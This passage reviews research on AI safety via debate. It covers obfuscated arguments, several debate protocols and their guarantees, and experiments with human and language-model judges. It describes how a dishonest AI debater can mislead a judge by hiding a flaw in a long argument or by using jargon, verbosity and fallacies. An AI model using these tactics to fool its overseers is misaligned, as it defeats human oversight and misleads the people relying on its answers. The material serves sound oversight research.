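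The drawback is that debaters can then use only arguments short enough to write out. Debate was attractive because it seemed to let a judge rely on arguments far too long for anyone to write or read. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

MA is short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a wizard with unlimited computing power who sends Arthur a single message. Arthur has only polynomial time to check it, but he can toss coins to decide what to check. A problem is in MA if it meets two conditions:

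- When the answer is yes, Merlin can send some message that convinces Arthur with a probability of at least two thirds.
- When the answer is no, no message convinces Arthur with a probability above one third.

Arthur can make mistakes much rarer by repeating the check with new coin tosses, so MA is similar to NP, except that the checker can use randomness. Merlin's message has to be short enough for Arthur to read, whereas the argument behind a debate in the PSPACE theorem can be exponentially long.

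Random checks are useful when a false conclusion requires many errors. If at least 30 percent of the steps in any argument for a false answer must be wrong, ten random checks will find an error about 97 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore think a judge can trust two kinds of argument, those small enough that a search would find a single flaw and those robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws.

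They believe many important decisions don't rest on either kind. An expert can be justifiably 90 percent confident in an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. The expert may rely on sophisticated concepts and trust them because of long experience rather than proof.

The same could be true of an AI model. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In a debate, the model could state how well the rule had worked on each half of its training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. The debaters could then repeat this step on smaller and smaller parts of the data. But neither would remember how the rule had performed on each part, because an efficient learner keeps the rule and discards the records. They would have no way to tell which part to challenge,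 even if both knew that the rule was good.

### The same problem in economic terms

In a disclosure game, Bob would count as informed about the fact that matters because he knows Alice's conclusion is false. There is also a statement that would prove it. If the error is in step 613, Bob could say so and the judge could check. But he can't tell this statement apart from 999 others that look just as promising.

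Lipman and Seppi's result, introduced earlier with the seller who names a grade, might seem to help because it requires so little proof. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives a version with a lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyer, who wants high damages, names a figure. The defendant's lawyer, who wants low damages, has a separate piece of evidence against each wrong figure but can show only one. The plaintiff's lawyer tells the truth for the same reason the seller did, and the judge doesn't need to know the range of possible figures.

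If there are 1,000 possible figures, the defendant's lawyer has 999 pieces of evidence but needs to show only the one that refutes the false figure the plaintiff's lawyer names. If the evidence is in 999 unlabelled boxes and there is time to open only ten, a false figure will survive about 99 percent of the time, and the plaintiff's lawyer will do best to exaggerate. Lipman and Seppi's result requires a speaker to show very little evidence, but it assumes that the speaker can find the relevant piece.

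The comparison with obfuscated arguments is useful but inexact. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) describes evidence by listing the messages each person can send in each state of the world. A message refutes a state if the person could not have sent it in that state. This description does not include computing power. Everyone in the RSA-2048 debate can see the number, and its factors follow from it. Standard economic models assume that people know everything that follows from what they know, so in such a model Bob would know the factors and could state them.

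Economists study limits on effort, though much of the literature assumes "normality", which means that a sender can present all their evidence at once. Ben-Porath and Lipman explain that this assumption rules out any effective limit on the time and effort needed to establish a claim. But normality fails for the defendant's lawyer, who can show only one piece of evidence, and the judge still learns the truth. In other models, presenting evidence lowers the sender's payoff. Both kinds of limit apply to someone who has already found the evidence, whereas Bob runs out of time while looking for it.

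One could adapt the model by removing from Bob's list every message that he can't find with the computation he has. The model would then correctly explain why Lipman and Seppi's guarantee fails, since Bob would have no message that refuted Alice's claim. But in the economic models, the state of the world determines the list before anyone speaks. In debate, Alice can change what Bob is able to prove by choosing a different argument for the same false answer. She can therefore drown out another sender's information, which Gentzkow and Kamenica's model rules out. In the earlier example of a certificate buried in 10,000 pages, the rival had the proof and only the customer couldn't find it, whereas with an obfuscated argument the rival can't find it either.

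Bob also can't easily defend a sound argument of his own, because he would have to prove that it contains no errors. Ben-Porath and Lipman illustrate this kind of difficulty with piano playing. Someone who can play can prove it by playing a piece, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, since a good pianist could also hit random keys. Similarly, Bob can't prove that his argument is sound by showing a single good step, although a single bad step would be enough to prove it flawed.

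In the economic model, a seller with a proof had a security level of 1. If Alice's argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, the judge accepts arguments that nobody refutes, and there is time to check only ten steps, Bob can guarantee only a 0.01 probability of winning. The debaters' payoffs are still strictly opposed, so Bob still has an incentive to correct the judge.

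## Can changed debate rules protect an honest debater from obfuscated arguments?

Under the classic rules, Alice can defend a false answer with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and Bob has a 1 percent chance of finding the wrong step in ten checks. Researchers have since published three new sets of rules meant to remove this advantage. All three restrict the arguments Alice may use, so some true claims can no longer win.

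### Alice writes out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But a developer can't pay experts to read every contract the model writes during training.

Their protocol has three steps in its simplest form:

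1. Alice writes out her whole argument.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, reading only the parts of the argument that it depends on. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Bob can find an error by working through the argument himself. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, but that can't make a wrong step correct. The honest side therefore wins on every question against every opponent, just as the seller with a proof did.

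People often disagree about a single step, so there is also a version of the debate for uncertain judgements. For example, in a debate about whether caffeine helps college students learn, Alice may have to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. She states the probability that a person would say it does, such as 3/4. She and Bob then each pick a random number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine whether the debate continues as if the study were flawed. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge asks a sample of people whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4. The honest debater wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure.

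The uncertain version works well only if small errors in individual judgements don't add up to a large error in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If every judgement's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. K is small for the average opinion of 1,000 people but large for whether an odd number of them said yes, because one changed answer reverses that result. The number of samples the judge needs is proportional to K². Even with K = 1, the published protocol's constants require roughly 20 million samples for one disputed step, although the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

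Alice may also propose the solution she defends, so the protocol covers problems whose solutions people could check if they had enough time. This is close to the limit Barnes and Christiano had identified for debaters with limited computation, and it excludes arguments too long to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later pointed out that an AI that writes code would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The protocol also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.

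### Alice has to find Bob's mistakes

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to very long arguments with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, splits up her claim as before. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is instead of having to choose where to object. Alice then has to show where he is wrong.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states a probability for it.
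2. Alice splits the current claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new estimates imply a change in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues from step 2.
5. The judge decides the last claim directly. If Bob gave it a probability of p and Alice said this was too low, she gains 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if it is false.

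The stakes rise from round to round, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each step a 90 percent chance of being right. His estimates can take account of one another, so he can add that exactly one of the ten is wrong, which fits his view that the conclusion is false. Alice then picks a step, says that 90 percent is too low, and the judge checks it. She gains 0.1 if the step is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong, so on average she gets

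0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice would also average zero by saying that 90 percent is too high, because she can't find the wrong step. Bob couldn't find it either, which is why he lost under the old rules.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any argument, not just one with a single hidden flaw. Their proof starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. If Alice has a way to tell his estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates so that it no longer works, then look for another. This takes only a limited number of adjustments, so the final Bob needs only a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's.

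Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the correct answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round, since he has to consider every combination of answers. The theorem treats that number as a constant, but it can be huge. If a question of length n needs an argument of about n² steps, and the argument has to tolerate errors of 0.1 in Bob's estimates, the theorem's formula gives on the order of 10,000 claims per round. No computer could go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The theorem therefore describes how Bob's computation grows with the length of the question, but it doesn't make that computation feasible.

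### What the guarantee means for each debater

An honest Alice has one strategy that guarantees her a minimum average payoff against every Bob, however powerful, provided that her argument meets a condition described below. Bob's guarantee is weaker. For every Alice, there is a Bob who can limit her payoff when she lies, but it may not be the same Bob for every Alice.

For this reason the theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other (the follower) will see it and respond as well as possible. For example, a shop that prints its prices for the year is a leader if its rival can read them before setting its own. Alice has to be the leader because the proof constructs Bob's estimates for one particular Alice, by playing her repeatedly against herself.

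Bob's estimates also need to match the truth only on average over a set of questions. If Alice is wrong on a fraction γ of them, Bob can limit her average payoff to about 1 − γ times what she would earn by always being right. At equilibrium she therefore answers nearly all the questions correctly, but the verdict in any one debate can still be wrong. Similarly, the politician in Ravindran and Cui's example could learn nothing even though each lobbyist did as well on average as if the politician had learned the truth.

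### Why true arguments can lose too

Suppose now that Alice's conclusion is true and depends on ten steps, all of them correct. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before, claiming that one step is wrong and that each has a 90 percent chance of being right. His estimate for the conclusion is then zero, when it should be 100 percent. But he has spread that error across the ten steps, so he is off by only ten points on any step Alice picks. In a deeper argument, he can make his errors shrink faster than the stakes grow.

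To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a stable decomposition. If Bob's probability for each smaller claim changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. Their main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so an error of ten points on each smaller claim must move the conclusion by less than five points. The ten-step argument falls far short of this requirement, because errors of ten points on each step can move its conclusion by a hundred.

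Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe the stability condition more simply in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. If Bob believes each smaller claim with 90 percent probability, he should believe the main claim with a higher probability, such as 95 percent. The smaller claims then work like separate pieces of evidence, and the main claim stands if enough of them are true. They stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because without it an honest Alice may lose but a dishonest Alice still doesn't gain.

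### Evidence that has to be independent

One way to make an argument stable is to support every human judgement in it with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the pieces are independent and there are enough of them. If each piece is wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong about 0.9 percent of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 0.03 percent.

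But if all eleven studies rely on the same dataset, they are all wrong whenever it is faulty, so the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time. A judge who checked any one study would see the same 10 percent error rate whether or not the studies were independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the judge more questions can't establish independence. Establishing it requires knowing how the evidence was produced. Their claim that safety doesn't depend on stability also has an exception here, because a developer who uses voting to create stability needs independent evidence for safety too.

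Even a slight correlation between errors limits how much additional evidence can help. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calculates this limit with a standard statistical formula. If the errors of any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of c, any number of pieces is worth at most 1/c independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 100. The forecasting errors of the three companies' models described earlier had an average correlation of 0.77, which would put the limit at about 1.3. Evidence that language models generate could therefore be much weaker than it looks.

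### Has the problem gone away?

Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she called the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* "a bit misleading". She thought the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post.

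Barnes notes that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. For her, the problem had always been how to reject obfuscated arguments without rejecting honest ones that look the same.

Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, replied that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments would still learn something important from the result. That seems right for anyone who thought a dishonest debater could always benefit from obfuscation. But his reply doesn't answer Barnes's point about true claims, and Irving agreed with her assessment.

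Barnes sees two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a short and stable argument for what they know. She thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second is that someone may design rules for recognising when the debaters would easily spot any false step. Mathematicians can often spot a false lemma easily, but nobody can easily tell whether a range of numbers contains a factor.

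In the discussion, a commenter also asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two must be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she has. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could build arguments that Bob couldn't handle.

### Fragile arguments lose at once

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol in which Bob no longer estimates anything. He either shows that Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few of its smaller claims or picks one of those claims to examine.

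Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them are and do. If she is wrong that most do, the true number is at most 49, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 1/4 chance of picking a lie.

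If Alice says only 50 papers support her, a single lie is enough to reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column is the first number in each row divided by the second. Before the debate, the organisers set a limit, s, on the sensitivity.

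With s = 4, Alice may rely on 66 supporting papers but loses at once if she relies on 60 or 50. The full protocol repeats the same steps at each level:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and answers each one. Her answers must imply her conclusion under a rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above s, Alice loses.
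3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d levels, the judge checks the claim they have reached. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

Suppose Alice has to support her answer about each paper with 99 smaller claims, and each of those with 99 more. The three levels end in 99³ = 970,299 claims that a judge could check. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of following a lie at each level, so he has at least a 1/64 chance of catching her. Running the debate about 190 times raises that chance to 95 percent.

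These figures apply to a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 percent of true claims at random, an honest Alice would have about an 85 percent chance of losing at least one of the 190 runs.

### Calculating the sensitivity

The measure in the table is called fractional block sensitivity, and it also covers arguments in which some claims matter more than others. Suppose a furnace is safe if its valve is genuine and it passed at least two of three pressure tests. Alice says that the valve is genuine and that the furnace passed all three tests. She could make an unsafe furnace appear safe by lying about the valve alone, or about any two of the tests.

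A set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they all changed is called a sensitive block. Bob gives each claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block B add up to at least 1. Among the weights that meet this condition, he chooses those with the smallest total:

minimise Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The valve needs a weight of 1 because it is a sensitive block by itself. Each test needs only 1/2 because any sensitive block of tests contains at least two. The weights add up to 2.5, which is the sensitivity. Bob picks each claim in proportion to its weight, so he checks the valve 40 percent of the time and each test 20 percent of the time. Whether Alice lied about the valve or about two tests, he has a 40 percent chance of picking a lie.

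This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and it has a twin with the same answer. In the twin, each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B of zero or more:

maximise Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every claim i.

This version measures how many ways there are to overturn the conclusion without using any one claim too often. An argument with many such ways is fragile. If a conclusion needs all n steps to be right, each step is a sensitive block by itself, so the sensitivity is n.

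If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most s, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/s. Over d levels, he catches her with a probability of at least 1/sᵈ.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so she can't do better. But in a single run, if Bob happened to know which paper Alice had lied about, he would do better by picking it than by choosing at random. After enough runs, choosing at random catches a lie almost every time, so no other strategy could do much better.

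Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol lets Bob use the same method against every Alice, and its guarantee holds for each question separately. Obfuscation gives Alice no advantage because Bob never has to work out which of her claims is false.

The paper also proves that no other rules could do much better with the same arguments. If every split has a sensitivity of at least s, any method that is right with probability 1 − e, whichever answer is true, needs at least (1 − 2e)sᵈ human judgements. With s = 4, three levels and 95 percent accuracy, the minimum is 58 judgements, and the protocol uses about 190. For any method that uses fewer than the minimum, some set of answers would reverse the conclusion but probably go unexamined.

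This lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, which the debaters can question but not look inside. It also counts the judgements that Bob looks up himself. If Bob already had a good idea of where errors tend to lie, he might do better, so the bound does not rule out the kind of rules that Barnes hopes for.

### Comparison with the economic guarantee

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity protocol |
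|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that can win | Those written out in full | Stable ones | Stable ones |
| Bob's task | Find the wrong step | Give probabilities that Alice can't fault | Pick a claim at random |
| Does one strategy for Bob work against every Alice? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where the guarantee holds | On each question | On average | On each question |

In the economic model, the seller with a proof had a security level of 1. In the earlier example, obfuscation reduced Bob's security level to 0.01. With 190 runs of the sensitivity protocol, Bob can guarantee about a 0.95 probability of exposing a false claim, and an honest Alice with a stable argument can guarantee a win. The rules achieve this by moving the burden of proof to Alice, who loses if her argument is fragile, even if nobody can find anything wrong with it.

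The rival's role has also changed. Milgrom and Roberts relied on a rival who knew the truth and had a reason to reveal it. Bob's method in the sensitivity protocol requires no knowledge of the subject, so a simple program with a random number generator could replace him. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also do without an informed rival. They show that a judge can verify a computation with a single AI system and some spot checks, if a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. They regard this as an advantage because debate requires two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful.

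A knowledgeable rival is still valuable when an argument is fragile. Chen and colleagues explain that a judge with a single AI system may then have to check every answer. In doubly-efficient debate, the rival, Bob, checks the answers, and the judge has to look at only one step.

All of these theorems concern what the debaters could achieve by playing well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work mostly analysed the game for a known judge and did not ask whether debaters would learn to play it.

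### Which questions have stable arguments?

Reviews of scientific evidence are the most natural case. Researchers who combine many studies often drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, which is an informal test of stability. Software can be another case, because a large set of overlapping tests can make it likely that a program works even if a reviewer doesn't trust any single test.

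A contract is a poor candidate because one comma can change its meaning. A mathematical proof is also a poor one, although software can check every line once someone has written it in a formal language. Pfau suggested testing debate on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the judge can't see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from their sense of what makes a proof natural, and he found it unclear what independent evidence would look like for such questions.

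Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had about 30 claims each when they were half finished, which suggests about 60 in a finished argument. If all 60 had to be right, the sensitivity would be 60, and Bob would need about 180 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single error, which is more work than checking all 60. The sensitivity protocol therefore saves no checking on a chain of necessary steps, and a debater can't win with a chain too long to check in full.

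Adding more derivations doesn't help either. Suppose Alice offers three separate derivations of ten steps each, and the judge accepts the conclusion if at least two are sound. A false conclusion now requires errors in two derivations, but Bob has 30 steps to choose from. His chance of picking a wrong step is 2/30, or 1/15, compared with 1/10 for a single derivation. Three derivations seem more convincing because two of them would rarely fail together by accident. The voting method described earlier relies on this, but a dishonest Alice can choose derivations that share a mistake.

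*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends the restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. This is persuasive when each judgement really is uncertain, since ten independent steps that are each 90 percent likely to be right have only a 35 percent chance of all being right. It is less persuasive when an expert has good reason to be almost certain of every step but can't convey that certainty to the judge.

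A claim that loses under these rules may therefore still be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 claims are true, and that 30 of the true ones have stable arguments. Those 30 win and the other 70 lose, including 20 that are true. A losing claim then has about a 29 percent chance of being true, and the judge can't tell which losing claims are true, just as buyers in Dye's model can't tell an uninformed seller from one hiding bad news.

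How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. Rejecting a true claim keeps a useful program from being used if Alice has to show that the program is safe before anyone runs it, but lets a dangerous program run if she has to show that it is dangerous before anyone stops it.

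## How capable must the judge be?

The sensitivity protocol ends when the judge decides one small claim, and its guarantee holds only if the judge decides correctly. Similarly, the economic guarantee holds only if Milgrom and Roberts's naive customer draws the right conclusion from every proof, although the customer needs no strategic insight.

### Reading a proof and settling a small question

If the seller proves that a furnace's grade is at least 2 and the rival proves that it is at most 2, a customer who can't combine the two statements might estimate 2.5, even though both shops behaved as the theory predicts.

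In a contest with two possible answers, let r be the probability that the customer acts correctly on the favoured side's best proof. The favoured side can then guarantee itself only a probability r of winning. The economic argument assumes that r is 1 for every proof, however long or technical.

In debate theory, the judge can skip most of the argument. The judge in the prime-counting debate only had to test whether one number was prime. But the whole verdict depends on that answer, and the judge has to know it or work it out without a certificate.

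A judge can have the decisive evidence and still pick the wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reviews 24 debates that its strongest judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

The other 12 debates were about general-knowledge questions, and only one went wrong because of the judge's logic. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater argued for a reading that suited its answer. The economic model doesn't include this problem, because its receiver always knows what the question means.

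Elasky and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Their results also depended on the critic's advantage over the judge, so a capable judge is not enough.

### How little the judge has to read

In principle, the judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits (yes-or-no values) that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to be sure of the right verdict.

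Suppose answering a question takes a calculation with a million steps. Each step combines two earlier yes-or-no values into a new one, for example by giving "yes" only if both are "yes". As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step and Bob names one that is wrong.

It takes 20 binary digits to name one step in a million. The judge reads those 20 digits, Alice's result for the step and the two values it depends on, which makes 23 bits. For a calculation with m steps, the total is

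log₂ m + 3.

The same method can shorten the judge's own work. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step that the judge would take to reach a verdict on it, and Bob points to a mistake if there is one. In this way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. (Their exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows the judge a fixed hint for each question length.)

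No method can do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can read fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. So if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 queries for a question of a million bits, regardless of its complexity. This is closer to a minimum than to a typical number, because the upper limit depends on how many steps the judge's procedure has. If the number of steps is the square of the question's length, the formula gives 43 bits, which is still a very small part of a transcript with a trillion entries.

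The judge uses most of those bits only to find where to look. Its only judgement is whether one step follows from two others. In a debate about medicine, the equivalent might be whether a study supports a claim, which people often disagree about. The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a judge would need if the debaters' computation were limited, or if the judge were a language model whose workings the debaters couldn't inspect.

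### Early experiments with a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first experiments with untrained debaters. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters quote a story that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models about hidden stories also helped weaker judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* included tasks with no hidden text, where debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

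Hidden-text tasks suit the naive receiver, because a checked quotation can settle the question and the judge only has to read it. Most of the human judges' errors in Khan and colleagues' debates came from the honest debater performing poorly, mainly by choosing the wrong quotations. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges sometimes missed a clear argument or stopped the debate after one round. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round or paying them more for correct verdicts, but neither remedy would help much if the judge can't follow the logic.

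### People who already have an opinion

Real judges usually have beliefs about a question before they hear a debate on it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Before and after each session, they gave a verdict and a confidence rating.

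In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds and cited sources. The judge could question either copy. In a consultancy session, one copy argued for a randomly assigned verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, across five conditions, on less familiar topics such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then given up. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the pair, each taking three turns of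 at most 100 words.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after each kind of session.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, skeptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

Debate helped people with mainstream views and skeptics equally, by about 7 points. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, made the mainstream group worse at judging and the skeptics somewhat better. This is why debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points in the mainstream group but by only 4.7 points, a statistically insignificant difference, among skeptics, a contrast that Rahman and colleagues emphasise.

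Consultants did the most harm to judges whose initial verdict was correct. When a consultant argued against a correct initial verdict, only 49 percent of judges still held it at the end. In the mainstream group, judges abandoned about 36 percent of their correct verdicts after consultancy and about 13 percent after debate. Much of the rival's value in these sessions therefore came from protecting judges from the other side, which is also the rival's role in the economic model.

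Carro and colleagues' gain of 16 points is larger, but it starts from 41.3 percent, which is below chance. The final scores for debate and consultancy were about 9 points apart. Non-specialists wrote the statements, and no expert checked them. The result is still encouraging because the debaters had no hidden text to quote and the judges knew little about the subjects.

In both studies, r is far below 1. After a debate in which one side defended the truth, people were wrong about 30 percent of the time in one study and 42 percent in the other. The more confident verdicts were more often right. When Carro and colleagues combined the single judges with those who later deliberated in groups, 61.3 percent of verdicts after debate were right. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 percent were right, but only 27.6 percent of verdicts were that confident.

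### Model judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, which many developers would prefer as judges because they are cheap.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
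| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, are statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

These judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so the debaters could tell them little that was new. The experiment mostly tested whether an argument could persuade a judge to abandon a correct answer. Gemma's result suggests that debate can make very weak judges less accurate. After reading two arguments, Gemma did no better than chance on questions it had usually answered correctly by itself.

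Carro and colleagues also instructed judge models to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the accuracy of misinformed Gemini 2.5 Pro judges from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, but lowered the accuracy of misinformed Claude Sonnet 4 judges from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. Carro and colleagues told the models to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

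Rahman and colleagues had better results when they assigned model judges the viewpoints of particular kinds of people. After debates, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent for ordinary model judges and 70.1 percent for people. Model judges can therefore match people on some tasks, but their scores vary too much between models and instructions for a developer to assume they will.

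### Rhetoric when the facts stay the same

In a disclosure game, the receiver responds only to what the evidence rules out, so a seller who proves a product's grade gains nothing from more impressive wording. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this assumption with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story, and neither could invent facts. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a culprit.

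The researchers used four stories and wrote a plain debate for each. They then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring** used information from early in the debate to frame what came later.
- **Verbosity** made the argument longer.
- **Fallacies** added faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon** added technical or legal language.

The researchers applied each style to each side and wrote two versions each time, producing 64 altered debates and 68 in all. Because the honest side used the styles as often as the dishonest side, the researchers could separate the effect of a style from the effect of being right.

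The styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59 percent of the time when it used one of these styles and about 41 percent when its opponent did. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, so the experiment doesn't show which style has the largest effect.

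The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric because Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their effect on language models. Six models read each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched toward the altered side and none switched away. They rewrote each debate that failed until it passed. Training might select for similar styles, since it rewards whatever wins, but the researchers did not test whether trained debaters would discover them.

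The changes were not purely stylistic either. The longer arguments included an extra supporting reason, which a sensible judge might properly take into account.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. The speaking order may not have caused this difference. It was fixed for each story, so the figures compare two stories with two others, which may have been harder.

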